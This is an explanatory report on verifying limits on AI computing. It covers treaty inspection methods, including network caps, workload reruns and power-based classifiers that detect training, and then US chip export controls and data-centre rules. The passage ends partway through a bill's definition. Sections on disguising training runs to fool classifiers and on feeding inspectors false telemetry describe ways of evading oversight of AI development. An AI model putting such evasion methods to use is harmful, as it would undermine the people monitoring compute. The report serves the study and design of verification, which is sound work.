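The slowest link in the table, at 100 kilobytes per second, would still be fast enough for a chatbot. According to the same analysis, Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month (a token is a word or part of a word). That is about 185 million tokens per second, or around 6,000 for each of 30,000 racks of 100 chips. Each rack would therefore need 20 to 25 kilobytes per second, so the limit would leave some room for text but rule out video. Loading a 100-gigabyte model over this link would take more than 11 days, so operators would need a separate, supervised connection for approved models.

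*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building and continued monitoring, but they wouldn't have to read any code.

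The chatbot company's promise not to train is a claim about how it uses the site. Replacing the fast cables makes it a claim about capability, because the site as configured can't put 10,000 chips to work on one model. Seals and cameras would have to reveal whether anyone had restored the fast links.

The limit prevents more training if the groups are smaller. On the treaty drafters' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s would take 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But they would reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, and the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in nine days. A network limit around groups of 128 could therefore enforce a training ceiling of 10^26 FLOP almost by itself, but it couldn't enforce the draft treaty's lower limits.

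Smaller groups of chips would make training slower, but they would also limit the size of the models a company could run. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but they have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each needs 2,000 gigabytes, so a company couldn't serve it from one group. With larger groups, inspectors would also have to know what the chips inside each group were doing.

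### What inspectors could do under Article VII

Article VII of the draft treaty requires each country to accept continuous on-site verification of total chip use at its declared clusters. The Coalition Technical Body chooses the methods. It can station inspectors at a site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. It can make the operator declare what the chips are working on, then rerun some of that work to check the declaration. It can also rely on mechanisms built into the chips or added to them, including some that would let the Executive Council disable the chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance.

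Besides limiting the network, the technical body may cap the chips' arithmetic speed or the rate at which they read from memory. Halving a site's arithmetic speed doubles the time needed to finish a prohibited training run, which gives inspectors more time to detect it. However, a company whose inference needs the full speed would serve fewer customers.

Limits on numerical precision could separate AI from scientific computing. An H100 is about 15 times slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. If inspectors could restrict a physics laboratory with 10,000 H100s to 64-bit arithmetic, a training run of 10^24 FLOP at half the rated speed would take about five weeks, compared with a little over two days at 16-bit. The restriction would suit a laboratory whose simulations need high precision anyway, but would slow one that uses lower precision to save time.

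If the technical body decides that these methods can't show with confidence how chips are being used, the strictest provision requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. The chatbot company could therefore lose its service without having broken any rule. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres, because the tools for checking workloads aren't ready. Better tools would let owners turn them back on.

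Article VII also depends on a judgement that inference is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for such work to make a substantial difference. They warn that monitoring will become harder, and perhaps impossible, if capabilities advance far before governments reach an agreement. Inspectors would then have to examine what permitted models were being asked to do, and a site that ran no training could still break the agreement.

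### Checking declared work by running it again

To make rerunning possible, the operator records each job, including which model ran, what went in and what came out, and commits to the records so that it can't change them later. Inspectors pick some jobs at random, repeat the computation and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the records were false and rerunning a job always exposed a false record, 60 random reruns would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. In practice, small irregularities in hardware and software make reruns of accurately recorded jobs differ too, and current prototypes tolerate a mismatch of about 1 per cent.

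Both sides must trust the machine used for the rerun. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", since the operator fears leaks and the inspector fears a rigged result. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the work on several different systems to reduce the need to trust any one of them. Network taps would record traffic in and out of the operator's machines, and the evidence could tie each forward pass to a particular piece of hardware and time. *If you can't trust then verify* describes the design as a draft by a researcher named Cankaya, who cautions that many pieces still need extensive work.

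An audit of the records does not detect work that the operator left out of them. Inspectors therefore also need compute accounting, in which they add up the chip-hours that the verified jobs must have used and check that the difference between this total and what the site could have supplied is too small for a violation.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a related system, in which companies log all their computing in chip-hours and disclose how they divide it. The system is meant to slow AI progress by shifting computing away from research on more capable models, which falls from 66 per cent of the total to 20 per cent in the paper's example. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

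How much an error of that size matters depends on the limit. Suppose that 6 per cent of the chatbot company's chips, or 600 H100s, were missing from the accounts and could work together. At 16-bit precision and half their rated speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days and 10^26 in almost 11 years. The audit would therefore be useful for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP but inadequate for one of 10^24, unless another method, such as a network limit, kept the missing chips from working together.

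Cryptography might eventually replace some of the reruns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves that a specific model generated a specific reply. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but producing proofs uses about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary inference. Proving every reply is therefore impractical for a large service, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7 per cent to its GPU use. A valid proof also doesn't solve the accounting problem, because it contains no information about what the other chips were doing.

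### Experiments on recognising training

If training leaves a recognisable physical trace, inspectors could look for undeclared runs without reading anyone's data. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the idea in November 2024 and thought that classifying chips' work from signals such as power consumption would probably be difficult against a determined state. Two experiments in 2026 had encouraging results, though neither involved a working data centre with a hostile owner.

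Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors already built into NVIDIA chips to record nine signals once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of chip, then trained a classifier to recognise training. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, but it flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. At the chatbot company's site, that would mean some 300 false alarms among 10,000 chips in each round of readings. Inspectors could use such alarms to decide where to look more closely, but not as proof of a violation.

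The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. Each time, they tested it on a previously unseen family of disguises. The classifier still recognised 92 per cent on average, but it fell below 90 per cent on five of the 20 families. Its accuracy against the hardest cases ranged from 43 to 87 per cent.

These results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud company that monitors its customers can be fairly sure the readings are genuine, because the customers don't control the underlying machines. But an owner under inspection could use its control of the machines to send inspectors false figures. Rahman and Tajdari say that chips would need protected hardware to prevent this.

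An outside sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. The optimiser update, which is part of training but not inference, was especially recognisable because it draws power differently from the forward and backward passes.

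Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training they had disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth, which an additional rule raised to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, a run that would have taken the chatbot company a little over two days would take more than a week, so inspectors would have longer to find even a successfully disguised run by other means.

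The experiment used one chip, and the researchers tried only a few disguises. At a real site, inspectors would have to fit probes to many chips, protect them from tampering and probably stay there. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) investigates a cheaper arrangement, in which a meter outside the chips measures the load of a whole data centre. A large training run repeats the same steps, so the site's power draw should have a regular rhythm. However, the data came from a mathematical model rather than real data centres, and some other loads can look like training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes up the narrower task of checking a chip's current against the work its operator has declared. That may suit inspectors better, since Article VII would give them the declaration anyway.

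### Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and it accounts for a large share of the computation. A classifier could correctly label most of a site's chips as doing inference even though those chips were helping to train a model.

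A rule therefore has to specify whether the attempts count towards the limit. If the attempts use nine tenths of the computation and the rule covers only the parameter updates, a limit of 10^24 FLOP permits a project that uses 10^25 FLOP in total. Aguirre's cap avoids this by including the attempts.

Rerunning is a better defence here than measuring power. The model that makes the attempts changes during training, so its outputs shouldn't match those of the fixed model the operator declared. An inference-only rule that names the approved models makes this easier to check than one that permits inference in general. But it also blocks some legitimate work, since a company would need new approval to release a slightly improved chatbot.

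The margin for error is small, though. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the existing prototypes for verifying inference would probably do little to slow training, especially reinforcement learning. Stronger versions could probably gain at least a year, for example by proving that the declared inference accounts for more than 95 per cent of a site's computation. The author at first doubted that anyone could build them on short notice, but later became more optimistic.

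### Training methods that need less communication

A network limit works only while training needs much more communication than inference. Scher and colleagues limit their claim about bandwidth to the algorithms of 2025. Since the early days of large models, researchers have looked for ways to train with less traffic between sites, for ordinary reasons such as cost. If a new method cut the traffic tenfold, the 3.2 years in the bottom row of the table would fall to about four months with the same cables.

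Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training, which spreads one training run over many locations, as a core difficulty of verification. They suggest that sites with about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so an agreement might have to monitor even relatively small data centres. This also weakens the case for exempting small sites because they are used for inference, since each might look harmless on its own.

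The draft treaty responds by restricting research on distributed training that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Its technical body could also tighten the network limits as training methods improved. But a limit set too low would interfere with the chatbot, and if training ever needed no more communication than inference, no network limit could block training while allowing inference. Counting the chips would still show how much computation the site could do in total.

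### How much of this works now

Governments could start counting chips immediately if they let each other's inspectors into data centres. Scher and Thiergart think network limits also need little new technology. But they said in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. One of the quicker methods to develop is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control its connections. They estimated that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

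Other assessments are more hopeful, partly because they concern less demanding tasks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could verify the amount of computing, and how it is divided between training and inference, today or in the near future. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. It suggests that they could verify rules on data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about whether the technical methods would work against a determined state.

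Measuring only how much computing goes to training and how much to inference may be too coarse. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals are not enough to guard against covert development. Reinforcement learning is one reason to agree, because much of the computing used to train a model this way is counted as inference.

More detailed checks are at the pilot stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports that it is building a trial system for rerunning workloads. Amodo has an interest in the technology, but it recommends combining the system with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits rather than relying on it alone. An agreement signed in the near future would probably need network limits, many inspectors and some idle chips, and fine distinctions between kinds of AI work would have to come later.

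### What inspectors would have to see

Checking what chips do exposes more than counting them. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What inspectors examine | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Machine halls, serial numbers, delivery records | The site's location and total capacity |
| Limiting the network | Cables, switches, volume of traffic | The layout of the site |
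| Measuring power | Current drawn by the chips or the building | When the site is busy, and possibly details of the models |
| Rerunning work | Models, code, inputs and outputs | Business secrets and customers' data |

Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals of the same general kind as power measurements to recover the structure and parameters of AI models. An inspector's power probe could therefore also be used for spying, so an owner would have reason to restrict how finely it records.

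The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described this problem for arms control in general. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their account to an imagined AI agreement that requires the United States and China to declare training runs above a set size and let each other monitor them. Additional checks might reveal something of strategic value, but restricting the inspectors would leave more doubt about compliance.

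Daley argues that improved analysis would let inspectors detect more violations from the same readings, but would also let them infer more secrets. A government that accepted power meters when it signed the agreement might regret it once its rival had better software. Domestic opponents of the agreement could cite any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

He compares the choice with the test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, because earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators on AI could similarly limit the number of chips and how they are connected, which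 inspectors can check fairly discreetly, and leave out some rules about what the chips compute.

Privacy-preserving computation might ease the conflict. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. FlashProve is an early example for inference. Amodo wants the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while the operator keeps its models and its customers' data private. Inspectors would still need to check the building, because a proof about declared chips can't rule out undeclared ones nearby.

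Article VII accounts for this conflict by treating sensitive sites differently. A military data centre could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors than the chatbot company's. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, but concede that it might fail if countries saw the differences as unfair. This treatment also gives the rival the least evidence about the sites it probably suspects most. The power-off rule still applies to those sites. If the technical body couldn't get enough assurance under the restrictions, the military would have to give inspectors more access or switch off its chips.

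## United States rules on AI chips and data centres

The United States has restricted AI computing since October 2022 without a treaty, and largely without inspectors like those Article VII would send. It mainly uses export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain chips to certain buyers. Officials decide on the licence before the buyer uses the chips, so they have to judge what the chips could do, what the buyer wants them for, or both.

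The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs these controls for the Commerce Department, justifies them by arguing that AI models trained on advanced chips can help design surveillance systems and weapons of mass destruction, and that China wants such models to overtake the American military. But the bureau can't observe those uses when the chips are exported, so most of its rules are based on the chips' capabilities.

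### Performance limits in category 3A090

Category 3A090 covers advanced AI chips on the US list of controlled exports. One of its two measurements is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. At 16-bit precision, an H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8-bit precision the chip is twice as fast, but the multiplier is half as large, so the score is the same. TPP therefore avoids most of the ambiguity of a limit that gives a speed without a precision.

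Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could get round a limit on TPP by ordering a larger number of smaller chips. The bureau set these limits in October 2023:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

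A chip has to match only one row. Sellers need permission to send either kind to China, but 3A090.b has a lighter procedure, in which the seller notifies the bureau and waits to hear whether it may ship the chips.

So far this is a capability-based rule, and an engineer could apply it without knowing who the buyer is. The bureau then added an exception based on purpose. If a chip's maker has not "designed or marketed" it for use in data centres, the chip falls outside the category as long as its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more it stays in the category, but the seller can use the lighter procedure. (Nuclear export rules use a similar phrase, "especially designed or prepared".)

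### The consumer graphics card

The exception exists because gaming computers contain chips much like those in data centres. The table shows how the rule applies to two gaming chips and two data-centre chips, using scores calculated from NVIDIA's published speeds.

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | Data centres | 4,992 | 6.0 | Controlled |
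| H100 (2022) | Data centres | 15,824 | 19.4 | Controlled |
| RTX 4080 (2022) | Gaming | 3,119 | 8.2 | Not controlled |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Controlled, with the lighter procedure |

The RTX 4080's performance density is well above 5.92, so the same chip would fall into the strictest control category if NVIDIA sold it for servers. Because it is sold as a gaming card, it can be exported freely. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead adds up the computing capacity of chips regardless of their intended use. About five RTX 4080s equal one H100 in rated performance, and 81 would reach the treaty's threshold of 16 H100s.

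The rules go by the maker's purpose for a chip. If a company in Shenzhen buys a thousand gaming cards and bolts them into server racks, the cards stay outside the category, because the company's use doesn't change what NVIDIA designed or advertised. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that this already happens on a small scale. Chinese workshops have been refitting gaming cards with more memory or changing their shape to fit servers. NVIDIA's software licence forbids the use of many of these cards in data centres, but a workshop that rebuilds the hardware may ignore it.

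IAPS estimates that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. But it expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and five times faster by 2035. A determined Chinese buyer might still collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. That would be enough to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but not to keep up with the best models. The stockpile would probably be no more than a fifth as powerful as the AI chips that China makes for itself.

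The exception lets some AI computing power past the controls, though probably not enough to defeat them. IAPS recommends keeping it for now because nobody has proposed a purely technical rule that chip designers couldn't get round. It would eventually like to replace the exception. Until then, it wants the bureau to refuse the lighter procedure for any gaming card that proves very good at large AI workloads, which would add a product-by-product capability test to the purpose test.

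The alternative is to drop the purpose test and control every chip above a performance limit. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, has objected that such limits cover ordinary commercial products. It also warned in 2023 that broad controls imposed by one country alone encourage foreign customers to buy elsewhere. Other companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the first version of the rules required checks on tens of millions of items, and that cautious firms would "over-comply" by refusing legal sales.

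The bureau replied that it intended the controls to be as focused as possible and had made several changes to that end, such as simplifying the calculation for 3A090. It also named the categories of computers and other equipment that the chip limits affect, whereas the earlier text had covered any listed item above the limits. It was less willing to give companies more time, arguing that a six-month delay to the original rules would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers.

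The table partly supports the industry's complaint, because a 2022 gaming card had a higher TPP than the A100, NVIDIA's best data-centre chip in 2020. A fixed performance threshold will cover more consumer products every year, so the government will have to raise it, grant more exceptions or require licences for gaming hardware.

### Chips designed to fall just below a limit

Manufacturers can see from published limits exactly how much performance their chips can keep. The original rules of October 2022 controlled a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with a version of the H100 called the H800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, describes the H800 as specifically designed to comply with the rules.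 When the government dropped the link-speed test in 2023, NVIDIA brought out new chips to fit the new limits.

| Chip | Limit it had to stay below | Its own figure |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | Links of 600 gigabytes per second | 400 |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP of 4,800 | About 4,710 |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 |

It was legal to build slower chips to meet the limits, and the H20 is poor at training compared with the H100. But the limits' effectiveness depends on whether the lost performance was what made the chip dangerous.

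The limit on link speed mostly failed in the case of the H800. Chinese companies could buy the chip for nearly seven months, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model in under two months. The limit failed partly because it was so mild. The H800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, about four million times faster than the slowest network limit considered for inference-only data centres, 100 kilobytes per second.

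According to IFP, the H20 is about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, which the TPP limits weren't written to restrict. Leaving inference unrestricted seemed reasonable in 2023, but IFP argues that it no longer is, because developers now use inference to generate training data and to make the attempts that reinforcement learning depends on. IFP therefore proposed an additional limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its memory, because inference depends heavily on it.

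American law includes a limit on whole clusters, which is harder to design around than a limit on each chip. If a buyer needs seven H20s to match one H100, a per-chip limit allows all seven, whereas a cluster limit applies to their combined computing power.

### A supercomputer defined by speed and volume

The export regulations define a supercomputer as a computing "system" that can reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, a little under half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. A petaflop is a thousand trillion FLOP/s. About 1,500 H100s would meet the 64-bit test, so the chatbot company's 10,000 would far exceed it if they fit within that volume.

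A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into such a machine in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers chips far less powerful than those in category 3A090, down to 8 trillion operations per second, a speed that many phones now exceed. The regulations call this an "end-use" control, but in practice it depends on a facility's capability. The relevant end use is being part of a big machine, whether that machine designs missiles or forecasts the weather.

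In April 2025 IFP used this definition to argue that a pending sale was illegal. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three large Chinese technology companies, had ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s, or roughly 1.3 million chips. Each H20 was below the limits of category 3A090, so the sale depended on where the chips would end up. IFP's calculation was:

200 petaflops ÷ 74 trillion FLOP/s per chip ≈ 2,700 chips

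1.33 million chips ÷ 2,700 ≈ 490 clusters

To stay within the law, the three companies would have had to split their order among nearly 500 clusters, each too small to count as a supercomputer. IFP thought this very unlikely because companies normally prefer a few big clusters. It also estimated that 2,700 H20s in a standard layout, with aisles between the racks, would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the limit.

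IFP's other evidence concerned Tencent, which had trained its Hunyuan-Large model with a reported 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The run would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 H20s. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months, so IFP inferred that Tencent had probably used a larger cluster. This inference assumes that Tencent used H20s for the main run. The published code that mentions H20s covers only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a finished model, although IFP also cites an independent analysis that supports its reading.

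The definition is imprecise because a chip's measured speed depends on the number format used. IFP's figure of 74 trillion FLOP/s is for NVIDIA's TF32 format, which discards some digits to gain speed. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H20 performs 44 trillion FLOP/s, so a supercomputer would need about 4,500 of them. An order of 1.3 million chips would still be more than enough, but the difference could matter a great deal for a single site. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would reach only about 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is legal, but roughly 1,000 in TF32, which is five times the limit.

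The volume limit in the definition of a supercomputer presumably exists to separate one tightly connected machine from a building full of ordinary computers. But it measures how closely the chips are packed, when what matters is how well they communicate. On a literal reading, an owner who gave the racks in IFP's layout about three times as much room could have any number of chips without owning a supercomputer. The definition also depends on what counts as one "system". If 2,700 H20s stand in one hall but serve customers in separate groups of eight, a seller could argue that they are hundreds of systems.

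None of these points was tested. Shortly after IFP published its argument, NVIDIA disclosed that the government had told it to obtain a licence for H20 sales to China, because the chips might end up in a supercomputer there. The government did not have to prove that any such supercomputer existed, because under these regulations the bureau can require a licence by telling a company that a risk exists. This makes its task considerably easier than that of an inspector, who has to find a violation. In July 2025 the government reversed its position and told NVIDIA that it would grant the licences.

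### The thresholds for China since January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) further relaxed the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Officials had presumed they would refuse every application. They now consider an application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of refusal.

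An H100 would pass the first test easily. The bureau gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Based on AMD's published speeds, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. The government seems to have set this limit just above existing products, whereas NVIDIA had designed the H20 to fit under an earlier limit. According to Tom's Hardware, the H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, which the government had considered too risky to sell without a licence nine months earlier.

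Passing the two tests only gets an application considered. The seller must also certify, among other things, that:

- the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and total shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped within the United States;
- the buyer will check its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely;
- the chips are not for a prohibited military use;
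- an independent American laboratory has confirmed the chips' performance.

The laboratory test applies the capability part of the rule and is easy to carry out because the chips are still in the United States. The promises about customers and military use are purpose-based, and the bureau has to rely largely on paperwork to check them. The cap on shipments protects American supply. It is based on neither purpose nor capability, and it does not limit how many H200s one Chinese company may put in one building.

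The policy applies to end users in China and Macau, but, oddly, a Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of refusal. A rule based only on capability would treat both sites alike, and one based on military use might well be more lenient towards the foreign site, where Chinese officials have less control.

As far as the public record shows, few chips have been shipped under the policy. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported in February that NVIDIA had a licence to export a small number, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25 per cent duty. It was unclear whether China would let them in.

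### When a seller knows of a weapons or military use

Some controls depend almost entirely on purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains how they apply to training. A seller may need a licence to supply chips to a cloud company in any country if the seller knows that the company will use them to train a model for a Chinese firm and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An owner who transfers chips it already has, or an American who helps with the training, may need a licence under the same conditions.

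In these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company ignored obvious signs or deliberately avoided finding out. The guidance lists signs such as a buyer that has no website, gives a home address for an order far too large for one person, or cannot confirm that its building has enough power and cooling for the servers it wants.

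This makes a purpose-based rule more workable, because the government doesn't have to prove what the buyer intended, only what a reasonable seller would have concluded from the documents. But a model trained to write software can later help a military intelligence agency, even if there was no military purpose for the documents to reveal at the time of the sale.

The bureau partly makes up for this by advising sellers to look harder at any data centre with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips, because such a site could do a lot of AI training for customers from countries of concern. The chatbot company's site is about that size. Reaching 10 megawatts doesn't make a sale illegal or even subject to a licence, but it is a reason for the seller to ask what the data centre will be used for.

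### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't buy an H100 may be able to rent one over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. For years the bureau advised that a company renting out computing power needed no export licence, since it shipped nothing to the customer. The knowledge-based controls applied only if the provider knew about a military or weapons use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, bases the licence requirement on how much computing a data centre provides and to whom. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate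 parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

The limit applies to the computing that the customer gets, whatever the size of the site. The chatbot company could rent 700 of its 10,000 chips to a Chinese firm without a licence, whereas a much smaller site that rented out 800 would need one. The capacity of "linked data centres" that share work is added together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer over several buildings.

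A customer just below the limit, with 758 H100s running at 16-bit precision and half their rated speed, could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about three months. The customer might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but would then have to combine them over slow links.

The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre that bought its chips legally starts renting too many of them to a Chinese company two years later, it then needs a licence. The rule therefore covers declarations that were honest when made but have gone out of date. It works only if someone notices the change, and the bureau has made the industry responsible for that. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre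 won't give a supplier information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A refusal to answer therefore counts against the sale, much as it would count against an owner under Article VII.

The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping sites and social media, because it does not think they pose the same threat. This exemption depends on actual use, though the rule itself is based on capacity. ByteDance could rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to recommend videos, but not to train a chatbot. The operator will mostly rely on contracts and on what it can observe of its customer's work to tell the two apart.

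The bureau's power to do this is also in some doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), such a bill has passed the House of Representatives. A company challenging the new rule in court could cite both the bill and the bureau's old advice.

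The same rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan of January 2025 that would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. The government had never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a scheme for approving individual foreign data centres ended with it. IFP described a version of the scheme in which data centres had to agree to on-site inspections to receive larger quantities of chips. Data centres approved this way would have been the closest American equivalent to the declared facilities of an arms control treaty.

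### The 2023 order on clusters "for training AI"

Export rules don't apply when an American company buys American chips for a data centre in Texas, but President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered domestic computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the government. The order did not forbid anything or require a licence.

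Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster qualified only if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and if it had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

That capacity equals that of about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit, and the order did not specify which precision to use. Either number is thousands of times higher than the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. Only the largest sites would have qualified. Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 chips by early 2025, when IFP described it as the largest cluster in the world.

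The words "for training AI" at the end of the definition can be read in two ways. If they describe the capacity, the test is how fast the cluster could train a model, whatever its owner plans to use it for. If they describe the cluster, its purpose matters too. A company with 150,000 H100s could then say it had built them to answer customers' questions, and not report a site that could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

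The first reading fits the text better, because a "theoretical maximum" is a property of the hardware, whatever the owner plans to do with it. It also makes more sense for a reporting duty, which puts little burden on the owner. But a lawyer for the company could have argued otherwise, and the drafters could have prevented that by writing "usable for training AI".

The single-data-centre requirement left a wider gap, because two sites of 60,000 H100s each, joined by a fast link, would both have been exempt at 16-bit precision. The 2026 remote-access rule avoids this by counting linked sites together.

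In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule, which kept the reference to AI training and raised the networking figure to 300 gigabits per second. The rule never became final, and President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, so the definition is now only a precedent for drafters.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed laws on AI product safety, jobs, electricity prices and several other matters. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

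Section 3 defines an AI data centre as all the buildings, equipment and other fixed items, such as server racks, that share a site or stand on connected sites and have the same owner or operator. Companies under common control count as one, so an owner couldn't divide a site among subsidiaries. The facility must then meet one of two further tests:

- **Use:** it is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
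- **Capability:** its rated power capacity or peak load is "in excess of 20 megawatts", and it is designed or equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid.

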